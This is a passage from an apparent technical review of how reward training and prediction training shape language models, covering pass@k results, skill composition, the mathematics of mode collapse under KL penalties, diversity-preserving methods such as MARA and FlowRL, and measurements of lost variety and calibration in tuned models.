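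A model can also learn from groups without a success if training doesn't subtract the group's average reward. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, gave wrong answers a reward of −1. When every answer in a group is wrong, training then lowers the probability of those answers, which leaves more probability for answers the model hasn't tried. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, even though the penalties don't identify the correct answer.

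They argue that ordinary training mostly does the reverse. A model that solves a problem in one of eight attempts will almost certainly solve it within 256, so more training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 much but still makes the answers less varied. During standard training, the model began solving some problems that the base model had failed 256 times but stopped solving a larger number of others, so the total can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail 256 times in a row 60 percent of the time.

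The 2025 paper *ProRL* proposes much longer reward training. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), *ProRL* argues that this expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. Longer training alone does not have this effect. In the run by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 kept falling as training continued. In the standard training that Chen, Zheng and colleagues studied, going from 5 to 20 passes through the same problems raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3 to 37.7 percent but lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

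The difficulty of the problems also matters. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward from the start, backward from the result, or either way at random. They then trained it on reward and tested it on puzzles with six to nine steps, whereas the fine-tuning examples had two to five.

| Methods in the examples | Before reward training | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
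|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model whose examples included both methods learned which one suited each puzzle. Harder puzzles also made it better at carrying out the methods, but no model developed a method that was missing from its examples.

### Combining skills

New abilities may also come from combining old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model individual functions, such as f and g, but not the combination f(g(x)). With reward training, the model learned to combine them and applied this skill in new settings. So even if a base model fails to produce a complete solution, it may still learn to produce one through reward training.

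Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a different result. Their model learned to solve chains of three to five puzzles only if its fine-tuning examples had included chains of two. A model fine-tuned only on the separate skills did not improve. It may have solved the longer chains too rarely to learn from them, in which case shorter chains could have helped.

Practicing skills separately often isn't enough for a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately through reward training usually failed on problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not teach a model to combine them. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on chains of two problems and tested them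 on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 69.4 percent of these, compared with 40.3 percent after reward training on single problems.

Reward training can teach a model to combine skills without teaching it to find new kinds of solutions. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), reward-trained models wrote programs that solved combined simulation tasks, which they had almost never solved before training. They still scored near zero on tasks that required a qualitatively different approach.

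### Systems trained both ways

The strongest language models of 2026 were trained both to predict and on reward. If one of them solves a problem no person had solved, that shows the combination can go beyond its recorded data, but not how much each kind of training contributed. To separate the contributions, researchers need to compare a model with its base model on the same problems, with the same number of attempts. The largest base model in the comparisons by Yue and colleagues had 32 billion parameters, so their results cannot establish what longer and more varied reward training adds to the leading systems.

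## Why maximizing reward concentrates on few answers

Reward training often makes a language model more accurate on a single attempt but its answers less varied over many attempts. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model puts most of its probability on one or a few answers even though others are equally good. Some attribute this to problems in the training process, such as too little exploration. Others argue that even a perfectly trained model would collapse, because the distribution that maximizes the objective is itself collapsed.

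### The best distribution under each objective

Suppose the prompt is "Name a number whose square is 4." In the training text, 60 percent of the answers are 2, 30 percent are −2, and 10 percent are 16, which is wrong.

Prediction training has exactly one optimum here. As with the traffic survey, it is the model that reproduces all the recorded frequencies.

Now suppose a grader gives 1 point for either correct answer, 2 or −2, and 0 for the wrong answer, 16. The expected reward is the probability of answering 2 plus the probability of answering −2. Any model that never answers 16 gets the maximum expected reward, whether it always answers 2, always answers −2, or gives a mix of the two.

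If the grader gives −2 only 0.9 points, perhaps because it is a less common answer, the only optimal model always answers 2. Moving one percentage point of probability from −2 to 2 raises the expected reward by 0.001, however little probability −2 has. Under the log loss, each equal cut to an answer's probability increases the loss on that answer by more than the last.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that better exploration or a better reward would not remove this problem. Even if a model tried every possible text equally often and the reward matched human preferences perfectly, the optimal model would still produce only the top-scoring texts.

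### The optimum with a penalty for drift

Developers often add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before reward training. The objective becomes

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the optimum, define a target distribution G over answers y with rewards r(y):

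G(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β × [log G(y) − log π₀(y) + log Z]. When we substitute this into the objective, the terms with π₀ cancel, which leaves

β × log Z − β × KL(π‖G).

Z doesn't depend on the model being trained, and the divergence is zero only when π equals G, so the target G is the unique optimum.

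If the reference model reproduces the frequencies in the example and both correct answers earn a reward of 1, their probabilities are weighted by the same factor, exp(1/β), so the ratio between them stays 2:1 for every β. If −2 earns only 0.9, the ratio becomes 2 × exp(0.1/β), which depends heavily on β.

| β | Probability of 2 | Probability of −2 | Probability of 16 | Ratio of 2 to −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
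| 1 | 66% | 30% | 4% | 2.2:1 |
| 0.1 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0.0006% | 5.4:1 |
| 0.01 | 99.998% | 0.002% | Almost zero | 44,000:1 |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum with a KL penalty gives every answer some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that such a penalty prevents mode collapse. No answer becomes impossible, but at β = 0.01, a user would have to sample about 44,000 answers to see −2 once.

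### The Bayesian reading

The formula for G has the same form as Bayes' rule. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and G as the posterior. At β = 0.01, a reward difference of 0.1 between two answers has the same effect as an observation about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely under one answer as under the other. Reward training with a KL penalty then amounts to variational inference, which searches the distributions a network can represent for one close to the posterior.

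This reading separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it. For example, developers who want a model never to curse could choose a target that keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for clean texts and gives texts with curses zero probability. They could then train a model toward this target, or sample from the reference model and discard texts with curses.

The same target for correct answers assigns probability 2/3 to 2 and 1/3 to −2. A return-conditioned predictor asked for a correct answer would give these probabilities, and so would the optimum with a KL penalty as β approaches zero. So when an answer is simply right or wrong, a weakly penalized optimizer and a predictor conditioned on success have the same ideal behavior.

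Korbak and colleagues question whether reinforcement learning is a good framework for fine-tuning language models at all. They argue that maximizing reward without matching a target makes models degenerate, and they credit the penalty with preserving the reference model's variety. They also argue that methods that match a target without reinforcement learning work about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty.

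However, a posterior can be as concentrated as the result of plain maximization if the evidence is strong enough. The penalty preserves variety only if β is large enough compared with the differences in reward. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

### Collapse as the correct solution

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual settings define a target with little variety. The ratio between any two answers in the target follows from

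log [G(y₁)/G(y₂)] = log [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

At β = 0.001, a common value, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by more than 10⁴³. More computing power or better exploration can only bring the model closer to this target. If the rewards are equal, as they often are in mathematics, the last term is zero and the answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model. A correct method that the reference model rarely uses therefore stays rare compared with its usual method, whatever the value of β.

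When the rarer of two answers earns more reward, β determines which one the trained model prefers. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, a good answer earned 0.75 and a better one earned 1, but the reference model gave the better one about 15 percent as much probability as the good one. According to the formula, the two answers are equally likely after training at β = 0.132. In the simulation, the trained model preferred the more familiar answer at β = 0.15 and the better one at β = 0.10.

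GX-Chen and colleagues also asked a language model with 3 billion parameters for a random number, either 1 or 2. Either number earned 1 point if the answer had the right format. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving only one of the two numbers. In most of those runs it was 1, which the starting model gave more often.

The formula for equal rewards predicts that training preserves the starting ratio, so it can't explain the runs that settled on 2. How training moves toward its target must also affect the result.

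### The rule of thumb about KL divergence

Another common explanation is the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL, KL(π‖P), averages over the model's answers, while forward KL, KL(P‖π), averages over the target's. According to a textbook rule, minimizing reverse KL makes a model settle on one peak of the target, and minimizing forward KL makes it cover all of them. Prediction training minimizes forward KL from its data, and the derivation above shows that reward training with the usual penalty minimizes reverse KL to G.

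The rule works when the model is too simple to match the target. If we fit a single bell curve to a target with two separate peaks, reverse KL favors a narrow curve over one peak and forward KL favors a wide curve over both. A model flexible enough to match the target minimizes both divergences by matching it. With G as the target, such a model learns two peaks if G has two equally high peaks and one if G has only one, whichever divergence we minimize.

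Replacing the usual penalty with a forward one, KL(π₀‖π), does something else again. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum then has the form

β × π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Answers with equal rewards still keep their reference ratio. With rewards of 1 and 0.9 and β = 0.01, the ratio of 2 to −2 comes to about 34:1, far below 44,000:1 but still more concentrated than the reference model. The direction of the penalty therefore matters, but for a different reason than the rule suggests. It changes the target, and training with this penalty does not minimize forward KL to any fixed target.

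In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) defend the older explanation, arguing that GRPO collapses because it implicitly minimizes reverse KL. In their derivation, the target without an entropy bonus (a reward for variety) is the single best answer. But a model that always gives this answer also minimizes forward KL, so switching to forward KL would not restore variety.

Their remedy also changes the target. It adds a loss that spreads probability over each group of sampled answers in proportion to exp(reward/α), where α is a fixed temperature. This raised a measure of solution quality on difficult optimization problems from 40.1 to 43.9 percent, but the improvement is consistent with either explanation. Li et al. also blame reverse KL, and the gains from their alternative penalty are ambiguous in the same way.

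### How training moves between answers

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path of training instead of its optimum. Their model has one adjustable score zᵢ, called a logit, for each answer i, and chooses the answer with probability pᵢ proportional to exp(zᵢ). The advantage aᵢ is the answer's reward minus the model's current average reward. If training follows the exact gradient of expected reward in tiny steps, each logit changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ, and therefore

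d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

The probability appears in this equation because the model samples common answers more often, so training reinforces them more often. In the number example with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the average reward starts at 0.9 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.1. Although both earn the same reward, the logit of 2 rises at 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and that of −2 at only 0.03, so 2 becomes even more likely relative to −2.

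Under the equation, the ratio of 2 to −2 grows from 2:1 to about 4:1 as the error rate falls from 10 to 1 percent. It reaches about 10:1 at 0.1 percent and 30:1 at 0.01 percent.

Sinha and colleagues observed a similar drift on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The model reached both early in training, but under GRPO it soon went almost exclusively to the one with more paths, despite an entropy bonus.

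The equation doesn't support the paper's broad claim that maximizing expected reward makes collapse inevitable, whatever the exploration strategy, regularization or algorithm. If every answer earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and no probability changes. In the example, the probabilities of the correct answers drift apart only because there is also a wrong answer. As the wrong answer's probability approaches zero, the correct answers' advantages shrink, so the drift slows down instead of growing exponentially.

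An early lead also isn't a "point of no return", to use the paper's phrase. Suppose a model gives a 90 percent probability to an answer worth 0.9 points, and 5 percent each to answers worth 1 and 0 points. The average score is 0.86, so the common answer pulls further ahead of the best one at first. But once the wrong answer is rare enough, the average exceeds 0.9. The common answer then has a negative advantage, and the best answer catches up.

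The algorithm matters too. Natural-gradient methods measure the size of a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities, not its parameters. For this simple model, the factor p then disappears:

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = aᵢ − aⱼ = rᵢ − rⱼ.

Equally good answers now keep their starting ratio of 2:1. This agrees with the theorem by Shenfeld and colleagues that idealized training finds the successful policy closest to the starting one. If the rewards differ, the better answer's probability grows exponentially relative to the worse one's. After training for a time t, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(rt), where r is its reward. This is exactly the optimum with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/t, so stopping earlier has the same effect as a stronger penalty.

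A KL penalty in the objective adds a term to the equation that pulls the model back toward the reference model. When two correct answers earn equal rewards, a distribution that includes both can be stable only if their probabilities have the same ratio as in the reference model. Sinha and colleagues describe the penalty as only opposing the pressure to collapse, but in the exact calculation it changes where training ends.

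Maximizing expected reward is enough to make a slightly worse answer disappear. The drift between equally good answers comes from combining that objective with a particular kind of update. Real training also estimates the update from small samples, so chance could have pushed some of the runs with random numbers toward 2. When a group of answers happens to contain no correctly formatted 1, the update reinforces only 2.

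An earlier essay, Alex and Einhorn's *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also focuses on the update. Suppose a model continues a sentence with "wedding", which gets a reward of 1, or "party", which gets 0.5. Ordinary updates subtract the model's average reward from the reward received, and they raise the logit of "wedding" without limit. Alex and Einhorn instead subtract the estimated reward of the chosen word, so the updates stop once the estimates are accurate. If the two words start out equally likely, the model ends up choosing "wedding" about 62 percent of the time.

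In a small experiment with a repeated game, this update prevented the model from settling on one action, but the results varied between runs and the model may have been drifting toward random play. A commenter objected that variety isn't always desirable, since a good policy should almost always choose ice cream over a slap in the face.

### Choosing a more varied target

Several newer methods change the target distribution of training to prevent collapse. The comparison below uses the number example with β = 0.01.

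| Method | Target probability is proportional to | 2 to −2, rewards 1 and 1 | 2 to −2, rewards 1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL penalty | Reference probability × exp(reward/β) | 2:1 | 44,000:1 |
| MARA, threshold 0.9 | The same value for every answer above the threshold | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| Inverse probability scaling | Reward | 1:1 | 1.1:1 |
| GFlowNet | Reward | 1:1 | 1.1:1 |
| FlowRL | Reference probability × exp(15 × standardized reward) | 2:1 | More than 2:1, depending on the other rewards |

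**MARA.** GX-Chen and colleagues developed Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which raises the rewards of good answers just enough to cancel the reference model's preferences. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. In each batch, the program picks the good answer with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z, and gives every good answer y the reward

r(z) + β × [log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)].

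If 2 is the anchor, the reward for −2 becomes 1 + 0.01 × log 2, or about 1.007. This bonus makes the two answers equally likely in the target distribution. In the random-number task, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often and still learned the format.

The gains were less consistent elsewhere. On open-ended chat questions, the average number of distinct answers out of ten rose from 3.88 to 4.14 with the usual penalty and to 4.62 with a forward penalty. A measure based on differences in meaning hardly changed and stayed below the untrained model's score. In one drug-design task, MARA found about 4 percent more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but they covered fewer distinct regions of chemical space.

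MARA's target also counts each wording as a separate answer, so a solution with ten good wordings gets ten times the probability of a solution with one.

*SAGE*, another 2026 method, changes the reference model instead of the reward. It adjusts the reference at points where several lines of reasoning seem plausible, so the penalty favors the dominant one less.

**Inverse probability scaling.** Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the current probability of the answer, which cancels the factor p in their equation. Each logit then changes at the rate

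rᵢ − pᵢ × (sum of all rewards).

Rewards of 1, 1 and 0 sum to 2. The logit of the answer 2 changes at a rate of 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, and the logit of the answer −2 changes at a rate of 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, so the rarer answer catches up. The logits stop changing when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward.

In practice, the program estimates the probabilities by counting how often each outcome appears in a group of samples. The tests used puzzles with a known list of valid solutions, and a language model with 4 billion parameters had to find as many as possible. Replacing GRPO with this method raised the share found from 16 to 44 percent for causal diagrams, from 32 to 90 percent for block structures, and from 10 to 61 percent for logical expressions.

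Counting requires a program that can tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for such puzzles but hard for essays. The counts are also noisy. On causal diagrams, the share found was 18 percent with groups of 4 and between 33 and 44 percent with groups of 16, depending on how the program limited the weight of rare answers.

Another drawback of a target proportional to reward is that many mediocre answers can together get more probability than the best one. If one answer is worth 1 point and 100 others are worth 0.1 each, the best answer gets a probability of only 1 in 11.

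*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021) introduced generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which also sample answers in proportion to reward but build each one step by step. The method resembles water flowing through branching pipes. The flow into each intermediate step must equal the flow out of it, and the flow out of each finished answer equals that answer's reward.

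Suppose opening A leads to one answer and opening B to three, and each answer earns 1 point. Opening B then carries three quarters of the flow. The model chooses each opening in proportion to its flow, so each of the four answers has a probability of 25 percent.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapt this idea to language models. They train a model π to minimize

(log Z + log π(y) − 15 × r(y) − log π₀(y))²,

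where a second network estimates Z and r is the reward after standardization within a group of sampled answers. The loss is zero when π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(15 × r(y))/Z. This is the same family of targets as the optimum with a KL penalty, with 1/β = 15. Zhu and colleagues contrast matching a distribution with maximizing reward, but the formula makes this largely a contrast between a moderate penalty and a weak or absent one.

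The version used in training also divides the log-probabilities by the length of the answer, because long answers made training unstable. For answers of equal length, this multiplies the exponent by that length, which makes the target far more concentrated than the one given by the formula above.

FlowRL improved average results on mathematics by 10.0 percent over GRPO and 5.1 percent over PPO, another policy-gradient algorithm, and produced more varied solutions. In the puzzle tests by Sinha and colleagues, however, it found about as few valid solutions as GRPO (13, 27 and 11 percent). This may be partly because its target retains the reference model's preferences among equally good answers. *GFlowRL* (2026) keeps the approach but estimates Z from the sampled answers, because the second network became unstable when trained alongside very large models.

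### What remains of the contrast

A model trained to predict learns to match the frequencies in its training data. A model trained on reward with a KL penalty learns to match its reference model's distribution, reweighted toward answers with higher reward. Each objective has a single best distribution, which can be broad or narrow. Maximizing reward alone instead puts all the probability on the highest-reward answers, with no incentive to spread it among them when several tie.

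Inverse probability scaling makes the distinction between predictors and optimizers even less clear. Sinha and colleagues prove that it converges by showing that training steadily lowers the model's log loss on data in which each answer appears in proportion to its reward. The model learns from its own attempts and their rewards, as an optimizer does, but its ideal behavior is that of a predictor.

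Prediction training doesn't guarantee variety, because the variety of a predictor's answers depends on its training data. If the data contains one solution to each problem, or consists of answers from a collapsed model, a perfect predictor reproduces that narrow range. The variety of a reward-trained model's answers depends on its reference model, the differences in reward, the strength of the penalty and how far training has progressed.

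## How varied and calibrated the two kinds of model are in practice

The formulas for the best distribution assume a single objective and perfect training. Language models in use have gone through several kinds of training, so researchers measure the outcome directly. They sample many answers to the same prompt, or read the model's probabilities, and compare them with the frequencies the model should produce. Base models usually come closer to those frequencies than their later versions do, and much of the difference comes from supervised fine-tuning as well as from training on preferences or reward.

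### Stating a distribution without sampling from it

In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, prompts that describe a distribution and ask for one draw from it. For a coin that should land heads 0.5 percent of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8 percent. It could still identify the type and parameters of at least 90 percent of the target distributions in five of six families.

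The researchers measure total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1, and for the coin it is 0.673. Even a perfect sampler misses the target slightly in a finite number of draws, so they subtract the distance that such a sampler would show. The table gives the median error on 100 targets from families absent from the training, and scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following.

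| Method | Sampling error | Knowledge | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reward for matching the target | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The reward in the last row is twice the difference between an answer's target probability and its share of the model's other attempts at the same prompt. If an answer should appear 30 percent of the time and makes up 10 percent of the other attempts, its reward is 0.4. If it makes up 50 percent, its reward is -0.4. Unlike an ordinary reward, this one falls when the model overuses an answer, so training makes the model's answers more varied where the target spreads probability over several answers.

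Arabi and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so we can't tell from their results where the error came from. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions on five simple target distributions, such as a fair coin. After tuning, the average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. The base models were not good samplers either, since all three missed both uneven five-way targets by a wide margin.

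The Mistral model had no reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of raters' preferences. In the OLMo-2 models, whose developers released a version from every stage, the distance rose from 0.236 to 0.321 with supervised fine-tuning. It rose to 0.411 with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the preferred answer in each of many pairs, and to 0.442 with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The last stage added only about 15 percent of the total increase. More prediction training did not increase the distance in Qwen2.5. A version that continued to train on code and other text without instructions had a distance of 0.168, slightly lower than its base model's.

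Tuning also makes models less varied when they pick random numbers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability that models assign to each whole number in a range, which avoids sampling noise. All 15 tuned models had less uniform distributions than their base models. For numbers from 1 to 30, Gemma-3-4B's distance from a uniform distribution rose from 0.135 to 0.966, and the tuned model answered 17 with near certainty. The base models were prompted with two worked examples and the tuned models with a chat request, so some unknown part of the gap comes from the prompts.

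When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97 percent of calls. In surveys that Ansari cites, only 28.4 percent of people who had to name a digit chose 7, so the tuned model isn't simply copying human habits.

### Games and poems

Being predictable is a disadvantage in a game where the opponent can exploit it. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had Llama-3.1 models play rock-paper-scissors and a hiding game with seven locations. The opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. The only safe strategy is to choose uniformly at random. For the models with 70 billion parameters, the table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

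| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (Tulu) | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Preference training (Tulu) | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Full Tulu recipe, including reward training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own chat version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model also did best in both games at 8 billion parameters. As in the OLMo-2 comparison, most of the decline occurred before the reward stage. The chat versions became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. West and Potts compare this to how people tend to become more confident after a good result in a game.

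When the models wrote ten random numbers in a row instead of one, the overall frequencies became more even, but the tuned models rarely repeated a number. Truly random sequences of that length most often contained three repeats, as did the base models' sequences.

West and Potts also ran four small poetry contests, each with five poems from each of three models. In all four, human judges picked a base-model poem as the most original, but they never picked one as the most pleasant. Their overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). Training on such preferences would therefore favor pleasant poems over original ones.

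### Too little variety and too much

Uniform numbers and game strategies have a known correct distribution, but most prompts don't, so the natural comparison is with what people write. By that standard, a model can also be too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures this by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For the 70/30 drivers in the traffic survey, the chance is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. For a model that always answers "River Road", it is 1, which is 1.72 times the human figure. A ratio above 1 means too little variety, and below 1 too much.

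The researchers fine-tuned four models on answers to three large opinion surveys. They call the original models base models, but all four were already instruction-tuned. Three started with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth started close to the human level of 1. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, every model was within 10 percent of the human level on every survey. A small amount of data could move a model further from the human level. The fourth model's ratio on the American General Social Survey rose to 2.22 before coming back down.

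On programming problems, variety was measured by how similar two programs were in structure. Before fine-tuning, two models wrote more varied programs than human programmers did and two wrote less varied ones. The ratios between model and human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four ratios toward 1.

Chance errors in a small sample explain part of the early loss of variety. Suppose people choose two answers equally often, but one sample contains a 60/40 split and another a 40/60 split. The errors cancel on average, but a model that copies either sample gives the same answer twice in two tries with probability 0.52, above the correct 0.50. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap in this probability is at most the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the data to the model, which prediction training reduces. A divergence of 0.01 therefore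 allows a gap of at most 0.1. However, the ratio measures only variety, so a model that reverses the 70/30 split would still score a perfect 1.

### An early mistake about the cause

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an essay by the researcher janus, described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave far more concentrated answers than the base model davinci. Janus mistakenly added "due to RLHF" to the original title, which began the debate about which training method is to blame. After learning that OpenAI had not used RLHF for this model, janus removed those words and placed a correction at the top. The observations of the model's behavior are still valid.

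*Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains that OpenAI had used a similar method with the same human feedback data. It fine-tuned the model on human demonstrations and on model answers that raters had given the highest score. The model was trained with a prediction loss, but some of the examples were selected by human judgment, so the method resembles retraining on successes, which combines prediction with reward. The correction rules out RLHF as the cause in this case, but human preferences may still have played a part.

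A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that text-davinci-002 showed more collapse than a model trained with RLHF, and that some RLHF models gave more varied outputs than their base models. A commenter on the same post had the opposite impression from using text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. None of these comparisons isolated the effect of a single change in training.

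Kirk and colleagues (2024) compared models after each stage more systematically. According to Skobelev and colleagues, they found that RLHF reduced the variety of summaries, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference in instruction following.

### Narrow demonstrations

More recent work can separate the stages more clearly, because some developers now release every intermediate model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version was trained to reason on about 2.3 million examples generated by only two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and was trained further on examples from more sources. The RL-Zero models went straight from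 the base model to reward training. Changes are given in percentage points of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reward training | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety during training on a prediction loss. This is what an accurate predictor should do if its two teachers give similar answers. Further supervised training on broader data then recovered a median of 40 percent of the lost variety. The model's answers became less varied in meaning, though their wording often became more varied. Turning off the model's written reasoning did not restore the lost variety.

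The RL-Zero models may not have changed enough in training to test whether the reward objective reduces variety, though their 93 percent figure suggests it does not. On a set of school mathematics problems, they answered 49 to 61 percent correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think. On the same problems, the reward stage of the Instruct version removed variety equal to 37 percent of the base model's.

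### The reward objective

Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of the reward better in *MaD-RL*. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model to write its solutions in five languages about equally often, then rewarded it only for correct answers. Despite a KL penalty, the model came to write mostly in Chinese on school mathematics and mostly in Spanish on competition problems, and in programming it largely returned to Python, its original habit. The languages may have differed slightly in accuracy, which would also favor concentration, but no single human language dominated both sets of problems.

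Concentration can eventually hurt accuracy too, according to *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026). The paper groups two solutions into the same strategy if a training update that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if both respond similarly to updates from other solutions. In a check on mathematics problems, these groups largely matched methods that people would recognize as different. The paper proves that, under assumptions about step size and answer length, common reward methods put nearly all the probability for a problem on one strategy.

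In runs with five standard training methods, accuracy first rose and then often fell abruptly. Before the fall, there was a rise in an index that compares the updates that the sampled answers to one problem would cause. The index is 1 if the updates are unrelated and 16 if 16 answers would all cause the same update. To prevent the fall, the researchers gave the model four suggested ways to solve each problem and added a penalty when some of them gained probability faster than others.

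This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2026 AIME mathematics contest from 13.3 percent before reward training to 56.7 percent, compared with 43.3 percent for GRPO. GRPO with the same suggestions but no balancing penalty stayed at 43.3 percent, so the suggestions alone don't explain the gain. The balancing penalty could also have steadied training in some other way. The theory doesn't predict a fall in accuracy on four-option science questions, because its proof requires a wide range of possible answers. The experiments began with post-trained models, so they don't measure how many methods a base model would lose.

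### Raters' tastes and sampling settings

When the reward comes from people, their tastes can narrow a model's answers further. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that raters tend to favor text that is likely under a base model, even when the answers are equally correct. Suppose this preference adds α × log π₀(y) to the reward, where π₀ is the reference model. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy then weights equally good answers by their reference probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α is four times β, two such answers that started at 2:1 end up at 32:1. A perfect model of the raters' preferences would not prevent this, because raters really do prefer familiar text. This preference cannot explain collapse when a program checks the answers.

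Chat services often use sampling settings that favor likely words, such as a low temperature. These settings make concentration worse but explain little of these results. Ansari's probabilities come from the model before any such setting applies, and a common setting that discards the least likely 5 percent of options increased the distance from uniform by a median of only 0.035.

Raising the temperature doesn't undo the damage either. Jang and colleagues found that, for some targets, GPT-4o favored one answer so strongly that restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, while the service allows at most 2. In the tests by Arabi and colleagues, choosing the best temperature for each target removed only 19 percent of the error.

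### Confidence and accuracy

A model is calibrated if answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct 70 percent of the time. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training made it less so. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a general pattern that can occur even when accuracy improves.

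The training objectives suggest why. Suppose that on some type of question, a model's first choice is correct 70 percent of the time and its second choice 30 percent. A predictor minimizes its log loss by assigning the two answers those probabilities, which makes it calibrated. If it samples its answers from them, it is correct in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of its attempts. It would be correct 70 percent of the time if it always gave the first choice, so a reward for correctness favors putting all the probability on that answer.

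*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to whole answers. It measures a model's confidence by sampling several answers to a question, grouping those with the same meaning, and taking the largest group's share of the samples. If a base model were 70 percent confident on questions it gets right only 60 percent of the time, a simple shift of probability toward other answers would lower its loss, so training should already have made that shift. But the model can make this shift only if it can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer.

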